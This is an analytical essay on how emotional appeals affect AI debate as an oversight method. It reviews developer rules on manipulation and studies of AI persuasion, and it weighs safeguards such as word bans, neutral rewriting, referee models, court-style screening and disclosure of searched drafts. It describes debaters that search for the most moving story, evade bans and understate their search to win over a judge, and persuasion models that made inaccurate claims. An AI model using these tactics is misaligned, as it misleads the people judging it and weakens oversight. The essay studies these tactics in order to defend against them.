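Two leading AI companies have published rules on how their models may influence people. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends its Claude models to have. Anthropic wants Claude to change people's beliefs and actions only by legitimate means, which include appeals to emotion if they are "accurate and relevant". It defines manipulation as influence by illegitimate means that bypass people's "rational agency", and tells Claude not to use persuasion techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or biases.

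The invented patient fails this rule because the story is inaccurate. The story about the brother is accurate and arguably relevant, but A has exploited the judge's grief. The photograph probably passes. It might fail if the child was well enough to play football the next morning, because Anthropic lists selective emphasis as one way to create a false impression. The rule has no limit on how strong an emotional appeal can be, so a disproportionate appeal would break it only if the excess made the appeal inaccurate or exploited a bias.

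It is unclear whether the rule against manipulation covers a model assigned to one side of a debate. Anthropic treats non-manipulation as part of honesty, and says that honesty norms apply to sincere assertions but not to "performative" ones, which both parties know don't directly express the speaker's own views. Its examples of performative assertions include a persuasive essay that a user has requested. Businesses that build products on Claude can also turn off its default of giving balanced perspectives, for instance to provide one-sided material for debate practice.

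The exception makes sense for lying, because a judge who knows that A is arguing an assigned side won't mistake A's conclusion for A's opinion. It makes less sense for manipulation, because a grieving judge can know that a speech is one-sided and still be manipulated by it. Anthropic leaves some protection in place, since Claude's principles about avoiding harm still govern whether it should help with a task that involves manipulating people.

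The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) has a comparable rule that the model must never steer a user in pursuit of "an agenda of its own", and the methods OpenAI lists include psychological manipulation and selective emphasis. The rule doesn't define when an appeal to emotion becomes manipulation. It also fits debate poorly, because a debater's side is assigned and isn't the model's own agenda. OpenAI separately says it will not allow its models to be used for targeted or large-scale manipulation.

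According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, OpenAI reorganized the document on 29 October 2026 around five values, including honesty and human agency. Blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* reports that the company's most basic commitments, its "red-line principles", have not changed. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) adds that users and developers may explicitly ask the model to adopt a perspective, but the model shouldn't infer that they want this from what it thinks they want to hear. An instruction to argue for the drug would be an explicit request. Switching sides to suit a description of the judge, as the models often did in Carro and colleagues' experiment, looks much more like the behaviour OpenAI wants to prevent.

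Models don't always follow such documents, and OpenAI admits that its own models don't yet do so fully. *SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models from six developers, using test questions based on the published rules of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and language models to score the answers. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 79% on average but did worse on avoiding political manipulation. The models and rules are now out of date, so these scores are poor evidence about current systems.

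### Trying twenty versions

The photograph is the hardest of the three appeals to judge under the written rules, because A has told no lie and targeted no weakness. But even without deciding whether A manipulated anyone, the judge can see that the choice of photograph affects how much the reaction counts as evidence. A calculation with made-up figures shows why.

Suppose a description of some act makes the judge recoil 60% of the time if the act is wrong, and 10% of the time if it isn't. The judge starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the act is wrong. If A tells one version and the judge recoils, that single reaction should raise the chance to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.1), or about 86%.

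Now suppose A privately tries several versions and shows the judge one that works. If the versions are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* versions works is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is 60% or 10%. The judge sees the same thing as before, one story and one reaction, but should draw a much weaker conclusion:

| Versions tried | Chance of finding one that works if the act is wrong | Chance if the act is not wrong | What the judge should then believe |
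|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 10% | 86% |
| 2 | 84% | 19% | 82% |
| 5 | 99% | 41% | 71% |
| 10 | nearly 100% | 65% | 61% |
| 20 | nearly 100% | 88% | 53% |

With twenty versions, A is almost certain to find one that works if the act is wrong, and likely to find one even if it isn't, so the reaction is very weak evidence about whether the act is wrong. A judge who doesn't know about the search will still move to 86% confidence that it is. When the act is not wrong, the judge will reach this false conclusion in 88% of debates.

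The judge loses this evidence because A withholds the cases that didn't produce a strong reaction. A judge who saw all twenty reactions would expect about twelve strong ones if the act was wrong and about two if it wasn't, so the count would nearly settle the question. Journals cause the same problem when they publish only the experiments that found an effect, as seems to have happened with research on disgust.

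A debater can search for the most moving story in several ways. If the judge is an AI model, the debater might test its stories on a copy. If the judge is a person, it could use a program that predicts human reactions. The search can also happen during training, which leaves no rejected drafts to find, because a model that has won thousands of practice debates with a certain kind of story will tend to tell that kind of story.

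Real versions are not independent, so the loss is smaller than the table suggests. Twenty tellings of one child's story share the same child, illness and budget, and a judge who isn't moved by the first probably won't be moved by the fifth. If all twenty always produced the same reaction, A would gain nothing from searching and the judge could stay at 86%. If they were equivalent to about five independent versions, the judge should move to 71%. Searching across very different cases, such as a pond, a collapsed mine and a lifeboat, would probably cause a larger loss than searching through rewordings of one.

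Having B search too doesn't help much. The judge would then face two stories, each chosen from many as the most moving, and might learn little from reacting to either. The debater that searched harder could win for that reason alone. B can recover some of the lost evidence by presenting a new version of A's case, which A had no chance to select.

### What persuasive AI systems rely on

Researchers have built a search of roughly this kind. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 adults in Britain discussed political issues with AI models instructed to persuade them. The researchers trained a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. In some conversations, the persuading model then drafted at least 12 replies at each turn, and the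 participant saw only the one predicted to be most persuasive.

This selection moved opinions a further 2.3 points on a 100-point scale when the persuaders were two openly available Llama models. For commercial models such as GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, the average gain was about 0.6 points. The researchers suggest that these models' drafts may have been more alike, which left less to choose from. We would expect this if a search can achieve less when the versions are correlated. With the Llama models, selection also reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points, although nobody had asked for inaccurate claims.

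Hackenburg and his co-authors found that telling models to use facts and evidence made them more persuasive than telling them to use stories. They gave the models one of eight instructions at random. Models told simply to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.3 points on average, and models told to provide facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. None of the other strategies, including storytelling, added more than about 1.4 points to the effect of the plain instruction, and appealing to the listener's own moral values did worse than the plain instruction. Tailoring the conversation to the individual added less than half a point on average. That is mildly reassuring about the bereaved judge, but the models received people's political views and details such as age, and nothing as painful as a recent death.

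The persuasive claims were often wrong. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use information, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and 62% of them were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. The inaccuracy seems to have been a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told one model to fabricate information, it made more false claims but was not significantly more persuasive.

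*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports newer experiments comparing AI models with 56 elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues and had paid time to research them, but the AI models still moved opinions 4.6 points further. Coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them narrowed the gap. The AI's advantage over the coached debaters disappeared only when the researchers limited it to messages of about 50 words, sent at human speed, which cut its checkable claims per conversation from 37 to about 12.

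Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Participants were poor at noticing falsehoods. How much they thought the other party had made up was almost unrelated (*r* = 0.05) to the share of its claims that were inaccurate. Human persuaders who said they had relied more on stories, shared values or careful listening than on facts did no better than those who had led with information. Because they chose their own approach, this comparison is weaker evidence than the randomized instructions of 2025.

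One of the 2026 experiments is more like the health authority's debate. Participants talked either to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 or to a professional fundraiser, and could then give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, the charity in the Rokia experiment. Those who talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more than people who had chatted about something unrelated, and those who talked to a fundraiser gave about 7 pence more. The researchers had told the AI to explain in concrete terms what a donation achieves.

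That doesn't show that emotion played no part. Participants also rated the AI higher than the fundraisers at stirring their feelings, though they rated it higher on everything, perhaps because it had convinced them. A fact about what a few pounds can do for a sick child may itself be moving. The experiment shows that an AI instructed to inform people can raise money very effectively, but not how much of the effect came from sympathy.

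Few studies directly compare emotional appeals by humans and AI in debate. In *Decoding Human and AI Persuasion in National College Debate*, Wu, Zhang and Zhang (2025) compared 30 pieces of evidence that American college students had prepared for debates on a single topic with evidence that a GPT-4 model prepared from the same source texts. They found no significant difference in emotional appeal. Passages designed to arouse fear appeared in 37% of the students' material and 40% of the model's. The students did much better on logical reasoning, mostly because they explained causes and effects more often.

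With so few examples, the study could easily have missed a real difference. The model could choose only from texts the students had already found, and it was given no instructions about emotion and no reward for winning. The coding is also open to question. The researchers' example of a strongly emotional passage is a claim that human soldiers use excessive force "because of anger, fatigue, or fear", which mentions emotions but does little to arouse them. The result is weak evidence of what a newer model would do after thousands of rewarded debates.

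None of these persuaders faced an opponent. In a debate, B could point out that one of A's figures is false, and under the rules Irving and colleagues proposed, one exposed flaw would be enough to win. But if A makes 37 claims about the drug and B has room to answer five, a judge who doesn't follow that rule may credit A with the other 32. A debater rewarded for winning might therefore mention the child only briefly and spend the rest of its speech on survival rates.

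## Rules that limit what debaters may say

If a debater can search for the most moving story, developers might try to keep such stories from the judge. They could ban emotional language, have a program rewrite every statement in neutral words, let a referee model strike out unjustified appeals, or borrow the test that American courts use for prejudicial evidence. Each of these rules will sometimes remove a good argument, so whether a rule is worth adopting depends partly on how much harm emotional wording does.

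### How much emotional wording matters

Two experiments changed the emotional tone of arguments while trying to keep their content the same. *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred* started with 200 short fallacious arguments, such as personal attacks and hasty generalizations. AI models wrote 800 emotional versions by adding a personal story, describing a scene or inserting loaded words. Three people then judged each argument.

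The judges labelled about 91% of the originals as fallacious, but only about 86% of the emotional versions, a relative fall of 5.5%. Their F1 score on the harder task of naming the type of fallacy fell by 14.5%, from 0.56 to about 0.48. They rated the emotional versions only 0.04 standard deviations more convincing. Loaded words reduced the F1 score most with three of the four models, although versions with loaded words were, if anything, slightly less convincing than the originals. Emotional wording can apparently make bad reasoning harder to identify without making it much more convincing.

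The smaller of the two falls is hard to interpret. Every argument in the set was fallacious, so someone who called everything a fallacy would have had a perfect score. Emotion may have made people worse at seeing flaws or less willing to accuse a speaker of one, and only a comparison with sound arguments could show which. In a preliminary check, the models had preserved the original reasoning in only 89% of cases. The researchers then dropped a technique that often disrupted the reasoning, but if a few of the final versions were no longer fallacious, that would explain part of the five-point fall.

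People who reported feeling sad were worse at naming fallacies (0.34) than people who felt nothing (0.44), and those who reported enjoyment did best (0.53). This might worry debater B, since pity for a sick child is closer to sadness than to enjoyment. But the researchers did not assign these feelings, so the arguments that made people sad may have been harder to classify.

Chen and Eger (2025), in *Do Emotions Really Affect Argument Convincingness?*, studied persuasion more directly, using 250 pairs of English and German arguments. Both arguments in a pair supported the same side, but one was emotional and the other calm. OpenAI's GPT-4o then wrote a calmer version of the emotional argument and a more emotional version of the calm one. People ranked the original pair by how convincing the arguments were, and then ranked pairs that included the new versions. Chen and Eger didn't ask anyone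 to compare two versions of the same argument, because people might then have applied their opinions about whether emotion *ought* to persuade.

Changing the emotion left the ranking the same in roughly 54% to 62% of cases, depending on the source of the arguments. In parliamentary debates, emotion helped an argument about 8 percentage points more often than it hurt. In a German collection about health, law, finance and politics, it hurt in 30% of cases and helped in 14%.

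Emotion can have an effect without changing a ranking, because a much better argument will stay ahead even if the weaker one gains a little. Some of the changes may also be noise, since people don't always rank the same two arguments the same way twice. Still, neither experiment suggests that emotional wording usually decides who wins. But both used short texts, and neither included an opponent who could point out a fallacy or a debater trained to find the most effective wording.

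### Banning emotional language

The simplest rule penalizes any debater that uses emotional language. It applies to a speech's wording, whether or not the emotion is justified. Developers could enforce it with a detector like the one that Ziegenbein, Lange and colleagues (2023) describe in *Modeling Appropriate Language in Argumentation*, which detects several faults in online arguments. One is "toxic emotions", which they define as appeals that are deceptive or so intense that they leave readers no room for critical thought.

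Three people labelled 2,191 arguments for the project. They often disagreed about toxic emotions, with an agreement score of .36, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers counted an argument as toxic if at least one person flagged it, which gave them 594 examples. The detector scored an F1 of .74 on this category, a little below the individual annotators' average of .79.

Two further tests suggest that the detector did so well by relying heavily on vocabulary. When the researchers hid the topic of the discussion, its score barely changed, at .73. When they put all the words of the topic and the argument in random order, it still scored .69, compared with .47 for random guessing, even though nobody can tell from shuffled words who harmed whom or how badly. The detector could help enforce a ban on certain words, but it would be a poor guide to whether an emotion fits the facts.

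A ban on emotive words is also easy to evade. Debater A could write, "He is seven. He knows that he is dying. He has asked who will feed his rabbit." None of these sentences contains an emotive word, but together they are probably more moving than a speech that calls the case a "heartbreaking tragedy." A debater trained under the ban would learn to write this way, because it would still be rewarded for winning.

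The ban would also exclude words that debaters need. "Cruel", "degrading" and "betray" can arouse emotion, but they also express moral claims that the other side can dispute. A debater who thinks a punishment is cruel could list its effects without using the word, but would struggle to say what is wrong with it. A narrower ban on insults, exclamation marks and words like "heartbreaking" would remove very little that debaters need. It might be worthwhile, given how loaded words affected people's ability to name fallacies, but it would still allow most of A's story.

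### Rewriting every statement

A developer could have a program rewrite each speech in neutral words before the judge reads it, instead of penalizing debaters. Debater A would then gain nothing from calling the disease merciless, since the judge would never see the word. Nobody would have to decide whether a debater had misbehaved, but the program would need to change the tone of a speech without changing its claims.

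In *LLM-based Rewriting of Inappropriate Argumentation using Reinforcement Learning from Machine Feedback*, Ziegenbein, Skitalinskaya and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to rewrite inappropriate online arguments. They rewarded it for producing text that a classifier considered appropriate and for staying close to the original, and they varied the weight of the two rewards. They also paid five people to rewrite the same 225 test arguments by hand:

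| Who rewrote the arguments | Share the classifier then accepted | Similarity to the original (exact copy = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Model rewarded only for appropriateness | 96% | .25 |
| Model rewarded equally for both | 83% | .47 |
| Model rewarded more for similarity | 37% | .81 |
| People | 77% | .39 |

A low score on the automatic measure of similarity doesn't prove that a rewrite changed the meaning, because the measure can penalize a faithful paraphrase. But human raters also gave the first model the lowest score for preserving meaning, 2.65 out of 5, even though they ranked its rewrites best overall. In rare cases, raters complained that a rewrite had reversed or neutralized the original position, for instance by replacing "not" with "is". In an AI debate, such an error could make A argue for the vaccination programme instead of against it.

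The trained model was small, and many of the original arguments were rants, so a current model rewriting a competent speech should make fewer mistakes of this kind. Gradual loss of meaning may be harder to prevent. In *Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning*, Ziegenbein, Stahl and Wachsmuth (2026) trained a model to suggest small edits that an author can accept or reject one at a time. The classifier rated 42% of the arguments acceptable after one round of editing and about 66% after eleven, but similarity to the original fell from .74 to .50 as the small changes added up. People ranked the eleventh-round versions first in 82% of comparisons. Readers may therefore prefer a text that has drifted from what its author meant, and the judge in an AI debate would not have the original to compare it with.

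Two sentences that A might use in the child's story show what a rewriter can lose:

| A's sentence | Neutral version |
|---|---|
| "A merciless disease is stealing this little boy's life, week by heartbreaking week." | "The child is dying of a progressive disease." |
| "The authority gave his parents its word in March, they turned down a place in a drug trial because they believed it, and now it is about to betray them." | "The authority approved funding for the drug in March and is reconsidering its decision." |

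Neutral wording changes only the style of the first sentence, so the judge still learns that the child is dying and that the disease is getting worse. The neutral version of the second sentence leaves out the promise and the trial place that the parents gave up because they relied on it. Those facts might give the child a stronger claim than the five people the programme would save.

A better rewriter could keep both: "In March the authority told the parents that it would pay for the drug. They relied on this and declined a place in a drug trial. The authority may now decide not to pay." This omits only the word "betray", which is A's conclusion from the facts. But to write this version, the rewriter has to recognize that promises and reliance matter morally, and in other debates the two sides may disagree about which facts matter. Each debater could check the edited version of its speech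 and report missing facts. It shouldn't be able to reject edits for other reasons, because a debater trained to win would reject any edit that made its speech less persuasive.

### Whether neutral words favour the numbers

A more basic objection to neutral rewriting is that neutral wording is itself a frame. Suppose the program reduces the whole dispute to "Option 1 prevents one death and option 2 is expected to prevent five." This keeps almost all of B's argument, which was mainly a number, but omits A's, since A never denied that five is more than one. A judge who reads only this sentence will naturally compare the numbers, although A and B disagree about whether the numbers should settle the matter.

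Ziegenbein and colleagues warn that automatic editing could become "tone policing", which suppresses passionate or culturally specific ways of speaking. They say it could most affect marginalized groups whose style differs from the norms in the training data. They recommend that a human author review every suggestion.

The best reply is that calm language can express moral reasons, not only numbers. A can say, without emotive words, that the child faces near-certain death while each resident faces a tiny risk, or that the authority made a promise. If removing the emotive words leaves nothing of A's case, that is some evidence that A had no reason to offer. The rewriting program can also treat numbers as a frame that needs correcting. For example, it could require B to say how many people will die even with the programme, as well as how many it will save. A debate without rewriting also has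 frames, but each debater chooses its own.

This reply answers the objection that neutral wording must favour B, but it fails if some moral reasons are hard to recognize without feeling anything. On Cowan's and Milona's views, a judge might need to pity the child to appreciate what the child's death would mean, and a neutral sentence about near-certain death might not arouse enough pity. The same problem could hurt B, because people often respond weakly to larger numbers of deaths, and the word "five" in a neutral sentence doesn't strengthen that response. Neutral rewriting could therefore leave the judge with too little feeling for everyone involved. A developer who uses it should at least keep every reason a debater gives. Showing the judge both the original and the rewrite would be safer, though the judge would then see the emotive words.

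### A referee model

A referee model would read each speech before the judge does and strike out only the emotional appeals that the facts don't justify. For example, it could keep a frightening but accurate description of the child's illness and remove a claim that only a monster would choose the programme.

Chen and Eger tested whether two AI models, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, could make such judgments, using the human ratings from their 2026 study of how justified emotional appeals seem. Each model repeatedly revised its own instructions based on its mistakes on part of the data, then rated appeals it had not seen. The correlation with human ratings was only .31 for GPT-5.4-mini and .35 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

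The models did best at judging whether the context logically supported the argument (correlations of .36 and .40). The correlations were .33 and .37 for judging whether the strength of an appeal was in proportion to the facts. GPT-5.4-mini was especially poor at predicting what people find socially acceptable (.14), but that weakness matters less because a socially unacceptable appeal can still be fair.

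Human raters don't agree much either, so some of the models' errors reflect noise in the ratings. The correlation between two raters averaged between .285 and .39, depending on what they were rating. If two raters correlate at *r*, a rater should correlate with the average of three others at *r* / √((1 + 2*r*) / 3), which gives between .39 and .51. This benchmark is rough because Chen and Eger used majority votes rather than averages and had already discarded the least typical raters. But it suggests that the task was difficult and that the models did somewhat worse at it than an ordinary human rater would. The test covered only two models and simple prompting, and stronger or specially trained models might do better.

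A model can also match people on average while misjudging individual cases. Chen and Eger (2025) asked 11 older models to rank pairs of arguments that people had also ranked. Like people, most of the models usually kept their rankings when the emotion changed, and when they did change them, emotion helped more often than it hurt. But the models were poor at predicting how people would rank a particular pair or how emotion would affect that ranking, with F1 scores between .32 and .49 when there were three possible answers. Matching people on average is therefore weak evidence that a model would make a good referee, since a referee has to rule on particular appeals.

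A referee that removes unjustified emotional appeals could do more harm than good, even if it is fairly accurate. Suppose a debate contains ten emotional appeals, two of them unjustified. If the referee removes 70% of the unjustified appeals and 20% of the justified ones, it will remove 1.4 unjustified and 1.6 justified appeals on average, so more than half of what it removes should have stayed. These rates are invented, but the problem can arise whenever most appeals are justified.

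Better agreement with human raters would not be enough, because people can find an unjustified appeal convincing. A referee that followed Yu's standard would have to decide whether the authority should buy the drug. It would then be judging the debate, and the official judge would see only the arguments that the referee had allowed. Debaters would also learn during training which appeals the referee allows. A referee that only attached a warning would be less dangerous, since the judge could read the appeal and disagree with the warning.

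### A balancing test from the courtroom

American courts face a similar problem when evidence is relevant but likely to inflame a jury. Under Rule 403, which appears in Counsel Stack's *Federal Rules of Evidence*, a federal court may exclude relevant evidence if certain dangers substantially outweigh its value as proof. These dangers include unfair prejudice, misleading the jury, wasting time and needlessly repeating what other evidence has shown. The drafters' notes, reproduced in Justia's *rule 403*, define unfair prejudice as "an undue tendency to suggest decision on an improper basis", commonly an emotional one.

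Evidence isn't unfair simply because it hurts one side. *Rule 403 "Balancing"* explains that a confession would otherwise be the first thing excluded. The UNC School of Government's *Prejudice, Confusion, Waste of Time* makes the same point about North Carolina's version of the rule. The standard hard case is a gruesome photograph in a murder trial, which may show how the victim died but also make jurors want to punish somebody.

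The word "substantially" favours letting evidence in. The drafters also advised courts to consider alternatives to exclusion, according to the notes in Justia's *2013 US Code* (2013). One is a limiting instruction, in which the judge tells jurors to use the evidence for one purpose only. Courts can also consider whether the party could prove the same thing another way.

The Supreme Court relied on that second consideration in *Old Chief v. United States* (1997). The defendant, charged with possessing a gun after a conviction for a serious crime, offered to admit the conviction so that the jury wouldn't hear that it was for a violent assault. The Court held that the trial judge should have accepted the offer, because naming the crime added prejudice and almost no proof. But it treated this as an exception. It reasoned that prosecutors may usually present their evidence in full, partly because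 "a syllogism is not a story" and jurors need to see why a guilty verdict would be morally reasonable.

In an AI debate, someone other than the judge would have to apply such a test, because the judge can't easily forget a photograph after ruling it out. Suppose a separate screener, either a person or a model, applies it to A's case:

- *The diagnosis* stays in. It is upsetting, but it shows that the child will probably die without the drug, and A can't make the argument about concentrated risk without it.
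- *The photograph in the hospital corridor* depends on what B concedes. If B accepts that the child is gravely ill, the photograph proves little more, and the screener might replace it with a doctor's description.
- *The brother who reads aloud at the bedside* goes out if the judge has just lost a brother, because the detail hardly favours the drug and the danger to this judge's reasoning is considerable.
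- *The fifth retelling of the child's suffering* goes out as needless repetition.

The balancing test has an advantage over the other rules because it can exclude the detail about the brother based on who will hear it. A ban on emotional language would miss the detail, and a neutral rewriter would probably keep it, because it is a fact stated in plain words. The test also allows exclusion for needless repetition, which could limit a speech that wins by piling up factual claims. Rules about emotion don't address such speeches.

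Limiting instructions are a weaker safeguard. *Emotional Influence in the Courtroom*, from the Haub Advocacy Blog, expresses doubt that they work against emotion. Experiments are consistent with that doubt: advice failed to protect philosophers from framing effects, and a lesson about identifiable victims only lowered giving to Rokia. An instruction to use the photograph only as evidence of illness might do nothing, or it might make the judge discount the illness as well. With an AI judge, developers can avoid the problem by using a fresh copy that has never seen the excluded material.

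The test is hardest to apply to the moral question itself. In a murder trial, a juror's horror at a photograph doesn't help show who committed the crime, so the court can separate the photograph's value as proof from its emotional effect. When A and B debate what the authority owes the child, the judge's pity may be part of the evidence. A screener who agrees with Brady would say that A's photograph has no further value once A has stated every reason it might bring to mind. One who agrees with Milona might say that its value comes from the pity it arouses. Both could apply the rule carefully and still disagree about whether to show the judge the photograph.

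## Rules that let the opponent test an appeal

A screener has to guess how a photograph will affect the judge before the judge sees it. Developers could instead let A show the photograph and give B ways to find out what the judge is responding to. They could let B change details of A's case and get the judge's verdict on each version. They could require a debater who tells a moving story to let the judge compare it with a similar story from the other side. They could also require debaters to disclose the versions they considered, and warn the judge about known biases. These rules remove nothing from A's speech, so they avoid the main drawback of a ban, but they can fail in other ways.

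### Varying the child's case

One rule gives B the right to vary the case. After A's speech, the judge gives a provisional verdict and says how firmly they hold it. B then changes one detail at a time, and the judge gives a verdict on each new version. This applies Dennett's advice to "turn the knobs" on an intuition pump. The verdicts go on the record, so A can use them too.

Suppose the judge has heard the child's story and favours the drug. B replaces the child's name with "the patient" and changes nothing else. The judge still favours the drug. B restores the name and makes the patient forty-seven years old. The judge favours the drug less firmly. B makes him a child again and supposes that the programme would prevent ten deaths, then twenty. The judge switches to the programme at twenty. B then goes back to five deaths and describes someone who might be among them, a four-year-old girl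 called Hana who sleeps in her shoes so that she won't miss the nursery bus. The judge now favours the programme.

| B's change | If the judge still favours the drug | If the judge changes sides |
|---|---|---|
| Removes the name | The name probably wasn't deciding the matter | The verdict depended on a detail that gives the child no stronger claim |
| Makes the patient forty-seven | The child's age wasn't decisive | Age matters to the judge, so A has to defend it, and B can ask how old the people the vaccine protects are |
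| Raises the deaths prevented from five to twenty | The judge either gives the child's claim great weight or is ignoring the number, and a larger number may show which | The judge is counting the deaths, and gives the child's claim only limited extra weight |
| Gives one of the five a story | The verdict didn't depend on A being the only one with a story | The verdict depended at least partly on who had a story |

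Hana's story is the hardest for A to answer. It doesn't change anyone's risk, the number of deaths or any promise the authority made. If the judge had favoured the drug for one of those reasons, that reason would still apply. A could reply that the judge was right the first time and that B's story misled them. That may be true, but A would have to give a reason for buying the drug that doesn't depend on which side told the better story.

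If the judge had still favored the drug after hearing about Hana, A's case would have been stronger, because B would have tried and failed to remove A's biggest unfair advantage.

A single change of verdict may also be noise. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, the AI judge picked the same side in only about 85% of repeated debates on a question. B should put the original case to the judge again, unchanged, to see how often the verdict changes anyway. A human judge who has said "the drug" three times may instead say it a fourth time to avoid looking fickle. The order of the versions may also affect people's answers, as it did with philosophers.

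The best solution is to give each version to a judge who has seen no other. With an AI judge, developers can use a fresh copy each time. With people, they would have to compare large groups. If 70% of people favour the drug in the original case and 50% in a variant, researchers need about 93 people per version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Testing the original and four variants would take about 465 people. A research project could recruit that many, but nobody could do it for every debate.

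### A variant that nobody selected

Letting the opponent vary the case can also undo some of the damage done when a debater searches for the most moving version. The earlier calculation used invented chances that the judge would recoil, 60% if the act was wrong and 10% if it wasn't. After A searched through twenty versions, the judge's reaction justified only about 53% confidence that the act was wrong.

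Now suppose a computer draws a new version at random and the judge recoils again. Nobody selected this version for its effect, so the reaction is six times as likely if the act is wrong as if it isn't. The judge's 53% confidence that the act is wrong corresponds to odds of about 1.14 to 1, and multiplying by six gives about 6.8 to 1, or 87%. If the judge doesn't recoil, confidence should fall to about 34%, because that result is 40% likely if the act is wrong and 90% likely if it isn't.

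B can't select the version. If B privately tries twenty versions and presents one that doesn't move the judge, the judge should stay at 53%, because B would almost certainly find such a version whether or not the act is wrong. One solution would be for B to name the detail to change, a separate model to write ten versions with that change, and a computer to pick one.

The 87% figure also depends on the new version being independent of A's, so a story about a different patient in the same position would be more informative than a rewording of A's story.

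### How variants can mislead

Every variant is an intuition pump too. When Dennett turned Mr. Puppet into Captain Autonomy, he added details that pushed readers the other way. Hana's shoes do the same, and B chose them for the reason A chose the school place. If the judge changes sides after hearing about Hana, that shows the descriptions affect the verdict, but it doesn't show which verdict is right. A should therefore have the same right to vary B's cases, for example by asking the judge to consider Hana's case without the name or the shoes. A also needs a chance to respond because speaking second often helps with AI judges even without this rule.

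B could also propose absurd variants, such as one where the child grows up to start a war or one where the programme prevents a million deaths. Most judges would then decide against buying the drug, but A never said that the authority should buy it whatever the consequences. A's argument would seem weaker even though B hadn't addressed it. To prevent this, the rules could require B to say in advance which of A's claims a variant tests, though they shouldn't exclude a variant merely for being unrealistic.

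Both sides may also escalate. A answers Hana's story with one about the brother at the bedside, B answers with one about Hana's mother, and so on. Each story is a fair reply to the one before, but after six of them the judge has learned almost nothing new about the choice, and B has filled space it could have used to check A's survival figures. Limiting the number and length of variants would help, though a debater trained to win would learn to make shorter stories more emotional.

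### A matched case from the other side

Hana's story could also be allowed under a different rule. Whenever one debater describes an affected person at length, the other could get the same space to describe someone affected by the opposite decision, and the judge would respond only after considering both. Psychologists call judging options side by side *joint evaluation* and judging them one at a time *separate evaluation*. An AI debate already puts the drug and the programme side by side, but under this rule the judge would compare two stories instead of A's story and B's number.

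In the debate about human composting, for instance, the matched case for the image of the mother's face in wet straw would be her face in a coffin a few months after the funeral.

People often change their preferences when they move from separate to joint evaluation. *The Evaluability Hypothesis* (Hsee, 1996) attributes this to the difficulty of judging some features without a comparison. In one experiment, people imagined hiring a programmer to write in a computer language called KY. One candidate had written 70 KY programs and had mediocre grades, while the other had written 10 and had excellent grades. People who saw only one candidate offered an average of $32,700 to the one with excellent grades and $26,800 to the more experienced one. They knew what a good grade was but had no idea whether 70 programs was a lot. People who saw both candidates offered more to the experienced one, $33,200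 compared with $31,200.

A number of deaths, like a number of KY programs, can be hard to evaluate on its own. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) applies this explanation to a survey about birds dying in oil ponds. Separate groups said how much they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds a year, and the averages were $80, $78 and $88. If the judge neglects the five deaths because "five" means little by itself, comparing them with one death should help correct the mistake.

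But joint evaluation can also make people neglect something that matters. In another experiment that Hsee and colleagues review, people imagined settling a dispute with a neighbour over money. When they compared two settlements, 75% found it more acceptable to get $600 while the neighbour got $800 than for each to get $500. When they considered the settlements one at a time, 71% rated the equal split as more acceptable. The inequality was obvious either way, but it lost influence when the comparison made the extra $100 obvious too. Someone who thinks fairness should have decided the matter will say that joint evaluation worsened people's judgment.

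As with the equal split, a judge needs no comparison to see that the authority's promise to the child's family matters. The number of deaths is harder to evaluate alone, so matched cases might shift the judge's attention from the promise to the number, whether or not that is justified. Giving Hana a story might limit this shift by drawing attention to a person, but the judge would still see the numbers five and one side by side.

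Max Bazerman and colleagues suggested that people do what they want when they consider options separately and what they think they should do when they compare them. That would be a good reason to use joint evaluation in moral debates. But in the neighbour experiment, this explanation implies that people think they should choose the larger payment and merely want equal treatment, which is a strange description of a moral choice. Sunstein (2018) points out in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A* that the experiments don't settle whether either way of evaluating options is reliable.

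Telling people the usual range of a number can also make it meaningful. Hsee asked people what they would pay for two CD players, one of which had better sound but held fewer discs. Sound quality was given as a distortion figure that few people understood. People who saw both players offered more for the one with better sound, but when each person saw only one, the player that held more discs got higher offers. When Hsee told people the usual range of distortion figures, they offered more for better sound even if they saw only one player. Similarly, B could tell the judge how many deaths the authority usually prevents with the same amount of money. The judge would then have some idea of whether five is a lot, without having to compare the child with five strangers.

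In some disputes, one side has no story that fairly matches the other's. Under the rule, an abolitionist who described a child sold away from its mother would have had to let a planter respond with a story about losing his farm. A judge could hear both and give the planter's story little weight, but giving them equal space may suggest that they have equal claims. The rule should guarantee only a chance to present a matched case and leave the judge free to find it weak.

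### Disclosing the versions a debater considered

If A has to disclose that it tried twenty versions of an appeal, the judge knows to discount the one that worked. A tally of how all twenty did would be more useful because it would also include the failures. The judge should see only this tally, because reading all the drafts would expose the judge to twenty emotional appeals.

A debater should have to disclose what it was selecting for as well as how many drafts it tried, because the number alone can be misleading. A might write twenty drafts because it kept finding mistakes about the drug, or because it was testing which story moved a simulated judge the most. Developers would also have to keep a log, since a debater rewarded for winning has a reason to understate its search in its own report.

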